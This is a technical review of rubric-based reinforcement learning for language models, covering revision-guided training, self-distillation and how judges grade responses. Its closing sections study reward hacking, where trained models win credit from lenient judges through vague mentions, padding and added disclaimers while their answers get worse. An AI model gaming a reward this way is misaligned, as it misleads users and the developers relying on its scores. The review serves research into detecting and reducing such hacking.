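Removing the feedback lowered Qwen3's WritingBench score from 83.9 to 66.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to instability, because the revisions come from a different distribution than the one the update assumes. But the harm was mostly in writing. On the kinds of task the models had trained on, removing the feedback changed scores by less than 2 points in either direction, apart from a 6-point gain for Llama on HealthBench-500. In RuscaRL's test of the same choice, removing the criteria worked better.

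The bonus adds a tenth of a point out of eight in the worked group, yet it raised Llama's WritingBench score by a surprisingly large 4.3 points. It matters more when the drafts tie, because then only the bonus separates them. Variation between training runs may explain some of the remaining effect.

### Does practice in revising carry over?

The tests in the results table used ordinary prompts, so training with HeRL did improve unaided answers. It's less clear whether the model learned to meet the missed criteria unaided. A high-scoring revision also raises the group's mean, which penalises the weaker unguided responses more heavily, and that alone could improve answers. A useful control would include the revision's reward in the mean but leave its text out of the update. Researchers could also measure how many of the missed criteria the model later meets without feedback.

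HeRL directly teaches models to revise responses to meet missed criteria, and its effect on this skill is easier to see. On HealthBench-500, Zhang and colleagues gave trained Qwen3 models the criteria they had missed and let them revise over several rounds. The model trained with HeRL improved more from this feedback than the one with plain training. But the feedback came from the test's own rubric, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

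In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in mathematics, where the help is a hint or part of a solution. They point out that when both probabilities are computed with the help in the prompt, whether training improves unguided answers depends on how much guided and unguided responses overlap. They construct an example in which the best policy for the guided prompt is useless without the guidance. In their experiments, methods that train this way did worse than ordinary GRPO on models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. HeRL, however, improved models of similar size, perhaps because seven of the eight responses in each group are unguided.

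Their own remedy is to leave the help out of the new probability and keep it in the old one. This is the importance-sampling correction that Zhou and colleagues rejected for RuscaRL, and Agrawal and colleagues calculate what it does to the credit. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ unaided and $q$ with help, the correction multiplies the credit for guided successes and the blame for guided failures by, on average,

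$$\frac{p}{q}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

On a set of hard maths problems, showing the model the full solution raised its success rate from 9.1 to 79 per cent. At those rates, the correction leaves a guided success with 12 per cent of its credit and multiplies the weight of a guided failure by more than four. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average maths score by 3.9 points over GRPO. But when the model almost never meets a criterion unaided, $p/q$ is close to zero, so a guided success keeps almost no credit, and the correction has the same drawback as in RuscaRL.

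### A bound that explains little

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why revisions should help. They imagine an ideal reward $R_I$, under which every response gets the full weight of every criterion, and compare its policy gradient $g_I$ with the gradient $g_T$ of the actual reward. Their Proposition 3.1 states that

$$\|g_I-g_T\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\,\|w_-\|_1$$

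where $\|w_-\|_1$ is the total weight of the unmet criteria. They conclude that responses which meet more criteria give a better estimate of the ideal gradient.

But the ideal reward is the same for every response, so it doesn't favor any of them. Its gradient is a constant times the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. The proof in the paper's appendix relies on this fact. With $g_I=0$, the proposition shows only that the actual gradient is small when the unmet criteria carry little weight. This is true of a model that has almost nothing left to learn, and it doesn't explain why a revision would make training more accurate.

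The last steps of the proof also treat the unmet weight as a fixed number, although it varies between responses. If it were fixed, all rewards would be equal and the actual gradient would be zero as well. An earlier line gives a sounder bound:

$$\|g_T\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\,\sigma_R$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the reward. Like the theorem by Razin and colleagues, the bound implies that the gradient vanishes when rewards don't vary. This fits the group in the worked example, where the revision helps by making the rewards differ. But a larger spread in rewards loosens the bound, whereas Zhang and colleagues attribute HeRL's success to a tighter bound.

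### Training on the revision as an ordinary answer

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar method, RGR-GRPO, four months before HeRL. It also samples seven responses, shows the model the best one with its failed criteria, and adds the revision to the group. It differs from HeRL in two ways. If one of the seven responses already meets every criterion, RGR-GRPO samples an ordinary eighth response instead of a revision. When it trains on a revision, it leaves the draft and feedback out of the prompt, so the update directly makes the revision more likely as an answer to the question alone.

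HeRL's ablation suggests that this could destabilise training. RGR-GRPO limits the risk by replacing the usual ratio with

$$\frac{p}{p+0.1}$$

where $p$ is the token's probability without feedback. The push on a token's log-probability is then proportional to $0.1p/(p+0.1)^2$, which is largest for tokens with a probability of 10 per cent. A token at 1 per cent gets a third of that push, and one at 0.1 per cent gets a twenty-fifth. RISE-RL's loss gives a token at 1 per cent nearly its full weight. RGR-GRPO is therefore more cautious about the words the model would hardly ever write, which are often the ones a missing criterion needs.

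The training set has about 10,000 questions, mostly in maths, physics and chemistry. OpenAI's o3 wrote a reference answer and a rubric for each question. On average, a rubric has 1.3 factual criteria, which check results, and 3.4 process criteria, which check reasoning steps. A response that meets all the factual criteria gets the full reward whatever its reasoning, so the process criteria matter only for wrong answers, which can earn partial credit by meeting them.

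The table gives average scores over 12 benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.9 | 52.3 |
| Rubric reward | 43.6 | 53.7 |
| RGR-GRPO | 45.5 | 55.8 |

The main gains that Bi and colleagues report, such as 7.0 per cent in mathematics, are relative to the scores from training with the right-or-wrong reward. The 7B model averaged 65.4 on three maths tests with that reward and 70.0 with RGR-GRPO. RGR-GRPO also stayed ahead on a set of college science questions with up to 64 attempts per problem. On the maths part of that set, the untrained model overtook the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

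Most of the benefit depends on revising selectively. When the program revised a response in every group, the 7B model's average was 53.8, about the same as with the rubric reward alone. Without the function that replaces the ratio, the average was 54.5. Two other methods that train on guided responses as ordinary answers broke down after roughly 100 steps, with sudden jumps in entropy and response length. RGR-GRPO remained about as stable as training with the rubric reward alone, and it needed fewer revisions as the model improved.

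The comparison has two weaknesses. Bi and colleagues trained the plain versions with a KL penalty and clipping but removed both for RGR-GRPO, so the 2.1-point gain over the rubric reward may not come from the revisions alone. They also report the best of ten checkpoints for each method.

The feedback may also reveal the answer. The judge is given the question, the response and one criterion, but not the reference answer, so a factual criterion probably has to state the correct result. A model given this criterion before revising can copy the result and write a derivation that leads to it. The revision then gets the full reward even if the derivation is wrong, because the process criteria don't affect the reward once the results are right.

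## Teaching missed criteria through the model's own corrections

In HeRL and RGR-GRPO, the model writes a revision and then learns from it. Self-distillation instead uses a response that the model wrote without help, with no written revision. The program adds information to the prompt and recomputes the model's probabilities for each next token in that response. It then trains the model to give those probabilities without the added information.

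### One model as teacher and student

Researchers call the model with the extra information the teacher and the model without it the student, although both can have the same parameters. For a response $y$ to prompt $x$, with extra information $\xi$, training reduces

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\xi,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The program treats the teacher's probabilities as a fixed target and changes only the student's. It uses the forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's choices. The reverse KL divergence swaps the two distributions and averages over the student's choices.

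The choice between forward and reverse KL matters for behaviour that the student almost never shows. Suppose the student gives four next tokens probabilities of 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent, and only the last would begin the missing description of the X-ray. The teacher, which is the same model with the missed criterion in its prompt, gives that token 60 per cent and divides the rest in the old proportions. Under forward KL, the push on a token's logit is the teacher's probability minus the student's, so the rare token gets +0.59 even though no response contained it. One update with a step size of 1 raises its probability from 1 to 2.3 per cent. Under reverse KL, the push is multiplied by the student's small probability for the token, and the same update raises it to only 1.07 per cent.

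### Injecting a missing behaviour

CriPO (criterion-distilled policy optimization) adds self-distillation to ordinary GRPO. When a group has criteria that no response satisfies, the program picks the response with the highest advantage, because it needs the fewest changes. The program then builds a second prompt from the question, this response, the missed criteria with the largest weights (at most three), and an instruction to revise. In the four-response example, the prompt would include response 1 and C4.

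The program runs the old response through the model once more, with the second prompt in front, and records the teacher's probabilities at every position. The model never writes the revision, which saves a lot of compute. The student also trains on openings it writes itself, which avoids the mismatch that guided responses create.

At most positions the teacher would keep the old text. CriPO trains only on the smallest set of tokens that accounts for 95 per cent of the total divergence, which in one batch of medical prompts was 34.6 per cent of the tokens. If ten tokens have divergences of 2.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and six times 0.02, it uses the first four. The divergences at the remaining tokens mostly reflect the change of prompt. When Xia and colleagues removed this filter, Qwen3-4B's score on RaR-Medicine fell from 63.1 to 58.3, barely above GRPO's 57.8. Doubling the weight of the unfiltered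 loss didn't help, so the filter does more than strengthen the signal.

The distillation loss has a base coefficient of 0.05, which is multiplied by twice the share of responses whose advantage is zero or more. In the four-response example, this gives a weight of 0.025. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the weight rises to 0.1, so distillation has the most weight when GRPO contributes nothing.

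This method saves compute by calculating the teacher's probabilities only on the text of the old response, but this also limits what the model can learn from them. If the old response goes straight on to treatment, the loss can make the model more likely to start a sentence about X-ray findings, but it contains no target for the rest of that sentence. The model has to finish the sentence on its own in a later response, which GRPO can then reward.

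Xia and colleagues' tests of other divergences partly support the choice of forward KL. With reverse KL, CriPO scored 52.5 on RaR-Medicine, well below plain GRPO. But a version that uses only the sampled tokens scored 64.9, higher than forward KL, even though in theory it has the same average gradient as full reverse KL at any given position. Its responses were also twice as long, and Xia and colleagues kept forward KL as the more stable option.

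### Protecting useful words in a penalised response

Suppressed criteria are those that some responses meet but that training does not reinforce on balance. For these, CriPO shows the model a response with a negative advantage and asks for the opposite revision, one that changes or deletes whatever satisfies the criterion. Given this request, the model assigns a low probability to the words it would remove, which identifies them. The program selects up to ten tokens with a probability below 10 per cent.

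In the four-response example, response 2 meets C3 and has an advantage of −0.23. Suppose C3 requires an explanation of why the X-ray should come before endoscopy, and response 2 describes the X-ray as "quick and non-invasive". If the revising model gives "quick" a probability of 3 per cent, the program changes that token's advantage from −0.23 to +0.1. Most of the response keeps its penalty. The program uses +0.1 because response 1, the only response with a positive advantage, doesn't meet C3. If it did, the program would set the token's advantage to zero instead.

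The selected tokens correspond only roughly to content. Of 8,497 that Xia and colleagues classified, 44 per cent were punctuation, line breaks or other formatting, and 22 per cent carried subject matter. As a control, they corrected the same number of random tokens. On RaR-Medicine, this scored 61.6, compared with 63.1 for the full method and 61.4 with no correction, so choosing the right tokens seems to matter there. On HealthBench, correcting random tokens gave more than half of the full method's benefit.

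A response can meet a criterion such as "does not mention X" without containing any words that express it, which leaves no words to protect. Of the 708 suppressed criteria that Xia and colleagues sorted by type, 42 per cent required the response to be concise or to avoid some content.

### What CriPO gained

The table gives average scores on five medical and science benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and training times averaged over both models and subjects.

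| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 64.2 | – |
| Imitating answers written with the rubric | 50.3 | 58.8 | – |
| Self-distillation alone | 54.4 | 60.1 | – |
| GRPO | 61.2 | 69.1 | 17.4 |
| HeRL | 63.0 | 70.7 | 29.7 |
| RuscaRL | 62.6 | 71.2 | 27.5 |
| CriPO | 64.1 | 72.4 | 18.6 |

CriPO takes about 7 per cent longer than GRPO but reaches GRPO's final score in less than half the time. Its advantage over GRPO is fairly secure, since it held with a second judge and in three repeated runs of the 4B model in each subject. Its 1.2-point lead over RuscaRL comes from single runs.

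Xia and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with DAPO, which uses looser clipping and no KL penalty. Without self-distillation, DAPO scored 66.8 on RaR-Medicine, compared with 63.1 for GRPO with CriPO, and it also scored higher on the other two medical benchmarks. Adding CriPO to DAPO raised the three scores by 1.6, 0.3 and 1.6 points. Simpler changes that let rare tokens gain probability faster may therefore provide much of what CriPO adds to GRPO.

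### How few missing criteria came back

Behaviour injection reduced unexplored criteria less than one would expect from the scores. It cut the share of test prompts with at least one such criterion by 2.8 percentage points more than GRPO did in medicine, and by 5.5 points more in science. The average number of unexplored criteria fell from 3.01 to 2.85 in medicine and from 2.19 to 2.00 in science.

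In medicine, this amounts to at most a quarter of a criterion per prompt, or about 3 per cent of a typical rubric. A criterion counts as explored once one response in eight meets it, which adds little to the average score. Yet behaviour injection raised the RaR-Medicine score by 3.6 points, so most of the gain probably came from the model learning to meet more reliably the criteria that some responses already met.

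This is partly because the teacher often can't meet the criteria either. The table breaks down the results of Xia and colleagues' recovery test, which kept the best of the teacher's four revisions for each prompt.

| Model and subject | Criteria missed by all unguided responses | Met by the best revision | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 3.86 | 1.93 | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 3.20 | 1.98 | 62% |
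| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 2.92 | 1.25 | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 2.29 | 1.46 | 64% |

These rates may understate what the models can do. If the test used the training prompt, the teacher received at most three of the missed criteria, and some prompts had more.

Still, the result means that RuscaRL, RISE-RL, HeRL and CriPO, like every method that tells the model what it missed, can teach only what the model can do once told. If the model doesn't know what an X-ray of a diseased bowel looks like, asking it to describe one will produce either no description or a made-up one. That knowledge has to come from outside the model, for example from a stronger model's solutions, as in Cai and colleagues' curriculum.

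For Qwen3-4B in medicine, though, this is the smaller loss. The best revision met about two of the 3.2 missed criteria, but training reduced the number missed by at most a quarter of a criterion, so the model still needed to be told about most of the criteria it could meet by revising.

### Training from rubrics without a judge

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, measured the same loss on a larger scale. Their method, RGSD, drops GRPO and the judge. The student writes one response per prompt. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model with the full rubric in its prompt, assigns probabilities to that response, and the student learns to match them. The training loss is a compromise between forward and reverse KL, capped to limit extreme values. Nothing in the process checks whether a response meets a criterion, and the teacher's prompt lists the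 criteria without their weights.

The first column for each subject shows how much the untrained model's score rises when the rubric is in its prompt. The second shows how much the trained model gains without the rubric.

| Model | Medicine: rubric shown | Medicine: after training | Science: rubric shown | Science: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +44.0 | +8.0 | +31.0 | +2.4 |
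| Qwen2.5-7B | +45.0 | +11.9 | +35.0 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +46.2 | +7.5 | +35.4 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | +43.1 | +7.9 | +32.1 | +4.3 |

Training kept about 20 per cent of the improvement in medicine and 11 per cent in science. These shares are approximate because Rezaei and colleagues used different prompts and a more lenient judge for the "rubric shown" columns.

Even so, RGSD roughly matched GRPO. Across two benchmarks in each subject, its average gain was 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. GRPO needed about 1.0 million judge calls for the medical run and 1.6 million for the science run, while RGSD needed none. RGSD scored higher in 8 of the 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with Qwen3 models. However, GRPO's judge was GPT-4o-mini. With a stronger judge, GRPO matched RGSD on the medical test for Qwen2.5-7B and scored 39.2 in science, compared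 with RGSD's 35.9.

In more than 70 per cent of the medical responses that Qwen3 teacher models wrote with the rubric, the reasoning referred to the criteria, often by number, although the prompt told the models not to do this. A student trained on this reasoning would learn to cite criteria it had not been given. Rezaei and colleagues therefore trained only on the final answer, which raised scores by 2 to 4 points.

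*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a reason so little of the improvement survives. Under forward KL, the best a student can do is match the teacher's average over all the extra information that might accompany the same visible text. Suppose 30 per cent of the rubrics for questions like the one about the infant require X-ray findings. If the teacher starts describing them 60 per cent of the time when the rubric requires them and 1 per cent otherwise, the ideal student does so about 19 per cent of the time. Training can't close the remaining gap, because the visible text doesn't show which rubric applies.

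Rezaei and colleagues suggest measuring how much the model improves when shown the rubric as a quick test of whether self-distillation will work. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found this kind of measure unreliable in 16 setups with software agents, because information can help the teacher without the student learning from it. A better predictor is how much the information shifts the student's probabilities, and whether those shifts occur where the student makes mistakes.

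### When self-distillation harms reasoning

When Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with only their version of self-distillation, also using the full rubric, it scored about 4 points lower than before training. It improved slightly on the two datasets it trained on but lost 10 points on each of the other two medical benchmarks. *RELAY* (2026) also found that distillation alone did worse than GRPO on all four tests in the training subjects.

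The two teams' prompts for the teacher are nearly identical, so the prompt doesn't explain why Rezaei and colleagues had better results. A more likely cause is that their teacher is frozen, while in Xia and colleagues' formula the teacher is the current policy, so it changes along with the student.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a moving teacher does more damage in mathematics, even when it moves slowly. They attribute the harm to the model expressing less doubt. On 100 maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 13,054 tokens per response, including 182 uses of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With the full solution in its prompt, it averaged 1,873 tokens and 9 such words, and its accuracy rose from 30 to 98 per cent.

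Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct unguided responses and 800 correct guided ones. Its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8 per cent to 51.0 with the unguided responses and to 20.2 with the guided ones. The guided responses move confidently to the answer because it is in the prompt. A model that imitates them without having the answer commits to its first idea and doesn't go back to check it.

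Self-distillation on the model's own responses had a similar effect, lowering the AIME score by about 40 per cent when the teacher was given the full solution. To test whether suppressing doubt lowers accuracy, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express doubt. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, but by less than under self-distillation, so the loss of these expressions probably explains only part of the drop under self-distillation.

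The harm depends on how varied the problems are. With up to 128 training problems, the model learned them quickly through self-distillation, and its responses became up to eight times shorter. With 512, self-distillation did worse than GRPO even on the training problems. This may explain why earlier work found self-distillation helpful in chemistry, where the dataset had only six main types of question.

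*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such results, suggests as a rule of thumb that extra information is safe if the student could work it out from what it will see when used, and harmful if the student would have to assume it. Rubrics contain both kinds of information. A model that suspects necrotizing enterocolitis can work out that it should describe the likely X-ray findings. But if every response chooses endoscopy, the criterion "chooses an abdominal X-ray" is also unexplored, and distilling it teaches the model to name the right answer after reasoning that supports a different one.

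CriPO limits these risks by keeping GRPO as the main objective and showing the teacher only missed criteria. When the teacher saw the full rubric instead, CriPO's HealthBench score fell from 65.6 to 60.2. But keeping GRPO isn't always enough. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), which trained agents on multi-step tasks, adding self-distillation to GRPO made entropy explode within 40 steps and drove the reward to zero. CriPO is also sensitive to its settings. When Xia and colleagues trained on the tokens that made up 90 per cent of the divergence instead of 95, entropy rose about ninefold and training ran out of memory.

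### Learning when every attempt fails

Self-distillation can learn from groups of responses that all receive the same reward, which GRPO can't. In *TISD* (2026), 84 to 91 per cent of failed responses had an advantage of zero. To test whether a teacher could help with such failures, *TISD* found the point in each response where the teacher's and student's predictions differed most, inserted the teacher's token, and let the student continue without guidance. The student then succeeded 39.4 per cent of the time, compared with 24.4 per cent when it continued from its original token. But the teacher's prompt included a correct response to the same problem, and a model that fails every attempt can't supply one.

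*Self-Retrospection Distillation* gets around this by teaching the model to predict its mistakes. After a failed attempt, the model reads the attempt and the correct answer and writes a short diagnosis: the error, a general rule that would have avoided it, and a small example. The program merges the diagnoses from all the failed attempts in the group. The model also predicts what is likely to go wrong when it sees only the problem. Self-distillation then trains this prediction towards the one the model would make if it could also see the diagnoses. The loss excludes the solution's tokens, so any benefit to the solution has to come through shared parameters.

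When a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was trained on programming problems, every attempt failed in 98 per cent of groups, so the rewards within each of those groups were equal. With GRPO alone, the model's success rate on the training problems never exceeded 1.6 per cent and ended at zero, but it reached 60.6 per cent with the added loss. On held-out tests, adding the loss to GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 46.2 to 56.3 per cent in maths and from 36.9 to 45.2 per cent in programming.

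The 2B model may not have learned from failures alone. The remaining 2 per cent of groups contained successes, and a small early improvement could have made successes common enough for GRPO to take over, as happened after Sun and colleagues' warm-up. The model also draws on the correct answer when it writes its diagnoses. The prompt forbids it to state the answer, but a rule such as "count the overlap only once" can give away the crucial step.

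None of the study's ten benchmarks used rubrics. With a rubric, the list of missed criteria could replace the correct answer, and the model would learn to predict what its responses to a kind of question tend to leave out. This would work better for omissions that recur across many prompts, such as failing to describe likely test findings, than for a detail that appears in only one rubric.

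## Whether meeting more criteria means better answers

A rubric score goes up whenever the judge marks one more criterion as met. The judge may be wrong, and even when it is right, the response may have become worse in ways the rubric doesn't measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the responses on the same rubrics.

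### Credit that stronger judges reject

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent.

Part of the rise is expected, because genuine gains become rarer as training goes on while the judge keeps making mistakes. But the responses also got worse. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 31.6.

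*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with Qwen3-8B. On difficult HealthBench prompts, scores from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72 per cent, while those from a stronger judge peaked at 31 per cent around step 240 and then declined. On about 40 per cent of all criteria, GPT-4o-mini gave credit and the stronger judge didn't, while the reverse happened on at most 3.1 per cent.

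Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36 per cent, the response met only some parts of a criterion. In another 35 per cent, the response implied what the criterion required without stating it, or stated it without the required explanation. In the rest, the response contained something related but different. For the premature infant, a judge might accept "an X-ray would help confirm the diagnosis" as a description of what the X-ray might show.

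### Credit for missing content

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether credit for a criterion depends on the content it requires. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each, one with the required content removed and one with only generic statements removed. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

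| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the content made surprisingly little difference, but this doesn't mean that 82 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's credits were false. Some responses may have lacked the required content to begin with, and GPT-5.5 may have left traces of it in others.

Fan and Yoon point out that wrongly crediting a response with one criterion can reverse the sign of its advantage. In the four-response example, response 2 scores 4 points and has an advantage of −0.23. If the judge wrongly decides that it meets C4, its score rises to 5 and its advantage to +0.45, so training encourages the response for something it doesn't contain. Response 3's advantage drops from −0.23 to −0.45, even though the response is unchanged.

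### Why rare criteria are most exposed

Suppose a judge credits every response that meets the criterion, but also 5 per cent of those that miss it. If 1 per cent of 10,000 responses meet the criterion, 100 earn credit correctly and 495 earn it by mistake. The table gives the share of credits that are false at different success rates, for this judge and a more accurate one.

| True success rate | False credits, 5% error rate | False credits, 1% error rate |
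|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 31% | 8% |
| 1% | 83% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 91% |

When the judge credits only one response in a group of eight with meeting the criterion, that response gets a bonus even if the credit is wrong. If 1 per cent of responses meet the criterion and the judge wrongly credits 5 per cent of the rest, 39 per cent of groups contain a credited response, but only 8 per cent contain a real success. In four out of five groups where the criterion affects the update, every credit is false.

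False credits also make unexplored criteria harder to count. With the same judge, a criterion that the model never meets appears to be met in 34 per cent of groups. A small fall in the number of unexplored criteria could therefore be partly due to responses that are easier to misjudge.

Real judges are often less accurate than this. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, false credits made up about 5 per cent of all verdicts by GPT-OSS-120B. For GPT-4o-mini, the share was 10 per cent in medicine and 20 per cent in science. The tests didn't include Qwen3-32B, the judge used in training for RuscaRL and CriPO, but a related model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave false credit in 37 per cent of verdicts in medicine and 31 per cent in science. The error rates on unmet criteria alone must be higher, because these percentages also count verdicts on criteria that were met.

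If mistakes are random, they do less damage than these numbers suggest. Let $f$ be the chance that the judge credits a response that misses the criterion, and $n$ the chance that it overlooks a real success. If both are the same for all responses, the rate of credited responses is $q = f + (1-f-n)\,p$, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, q = (1-f-n)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

The exact gradient still points in the right direction as long as $f+n$ is below 1, which *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) assumes. Random mistakes cancel out over many groups, but a criterion that is rarely met provides few real successes to outweigh them.

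In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), randomly reversing 10 per cent of the rewards had no measurable effect on a small model's accuracy in school-level maths. Rewarding only the correct format preserved 16 to 30 per cent of the accuracy gain, although the model earned nearly the maximum reward. In another maths experiment, *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found that rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones. At a rate of 10 per cent, the first error lowered GRPO's average accuracy from 48.4 to 46.8, and the second lowered it to 47.8.

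A judge's systematic mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose 1 per cent of responses describe the X-ray findings, while 10 per cent mention them vaguely and the judge credits half of these. The judge then gives false credit to 5 per cent of all responses, as before. In a simplified policy with one logit for each kind of response, the exact update raises the logit for the vague mention 4.7 times as much as the logit for the real description, because the vague mention is ten times as common. The near-best response got the larger increase for the same reason in Huang and colleagues' example of coverage collapse. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known biases and found that this reliably reproduced reward hacking.

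Showing the model its criteria can help here, because credit is more reliable when real successes are common. If 90 per cent of guided responses meet a criterion, fewer than 1 per cent of the credits given by the 5-per-cent judge are false. Mahmoud and colleagues' strict panel confirmed that guidance produces real successes. Putting the rubric in the untrained model's prompt raised its score from 0.25 to 0.75 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.65 in science.

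### Higher scores, worse answers

Correct verdicts don't guarantee a better answer either. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger judges compare responses from before and after medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained model on 86 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78 per cent. The table gives the judges' average scores without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

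| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One possible reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that require a response to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the rate at which responses met the criteria for required content rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the rate for avoiding errors or unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest increase, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

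The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the decline, because judges were asked to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate response. On HealthBench questions, the same model's overall score fell by only 0.24 points.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested models on criteria that physicians wrote and that were kept out of training, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. Rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's ordinary HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. That score fell about as far with RuscaRL. One trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question.

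The same paper measured how edits to the untrained model's answers changed the training reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. However, the harm from training depended on the subject. In creative and practical writing, two judges without a rubric nearly always preferred the trained model's answers.

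### Longer responses

A longer response can meet more criteria, so methods that add missing content also tend to add length. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As responses to a prompt met more of the criteria that require content, they made more factual claims and more false ones, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed.

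Xia and colleagues report that CriPO produces longer responses than GRPO, and they interpret the extra length as richer content because the rewards also rise. But a judge that rewards coverage would also give higher rewards to padding that mentions the right topics. Comparing the two methods at equal length would help show whether the higher rewards come from richer content or from padding.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), adding new criteria during training raised a model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares responses in pairs, from 46.4 to 55.0 per cent. The gain was smaller when the test corrected for length, from 28.0 to 31.5 per cent.

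Length doesn't fully explain the low scores on the physicians' criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a version whose responses were 42 per cent shorter, and it still scored only 27.1. Ordinary rubric training had made responses four times as long, though, so this version probably still wrote more than twice as much as the untrained model. The paper's own method provides stronger evidence. It gives credit for related criteria only when a response meets them together, and the model trained this way scored 36.8 even though its responses averaged 9,800 characters.

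### Better judges and objective tests

A better training judge helps. When GPT-5.4 graded the answers without a rubric, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining loss shows that accurate grading isn't enough when the rubric leaves out important faults.

A second judge can reveal false credit, but it has to be more accurate than the first. Xia and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the judge in training and GPT-4o-mini in their main tests, then used Qwen3-32B again for their check with a different judge. CriPO beat GRPO under both judges, but the size of the gain sometimes depended on the judge. On LLMEval-Med, CriPO's advantage over GRPO for Qwen3-4B was 4.0 points when GPT-4o-mini judged and 0.6 when Qwen3-32B did. Strong judges can also disagree when they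 have no rubric. In science, one judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* preferred the untrained model in 1 per cent of decided comparisons, and another preferred it in 90 per cent.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less likely the model would be to write them without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores, so developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

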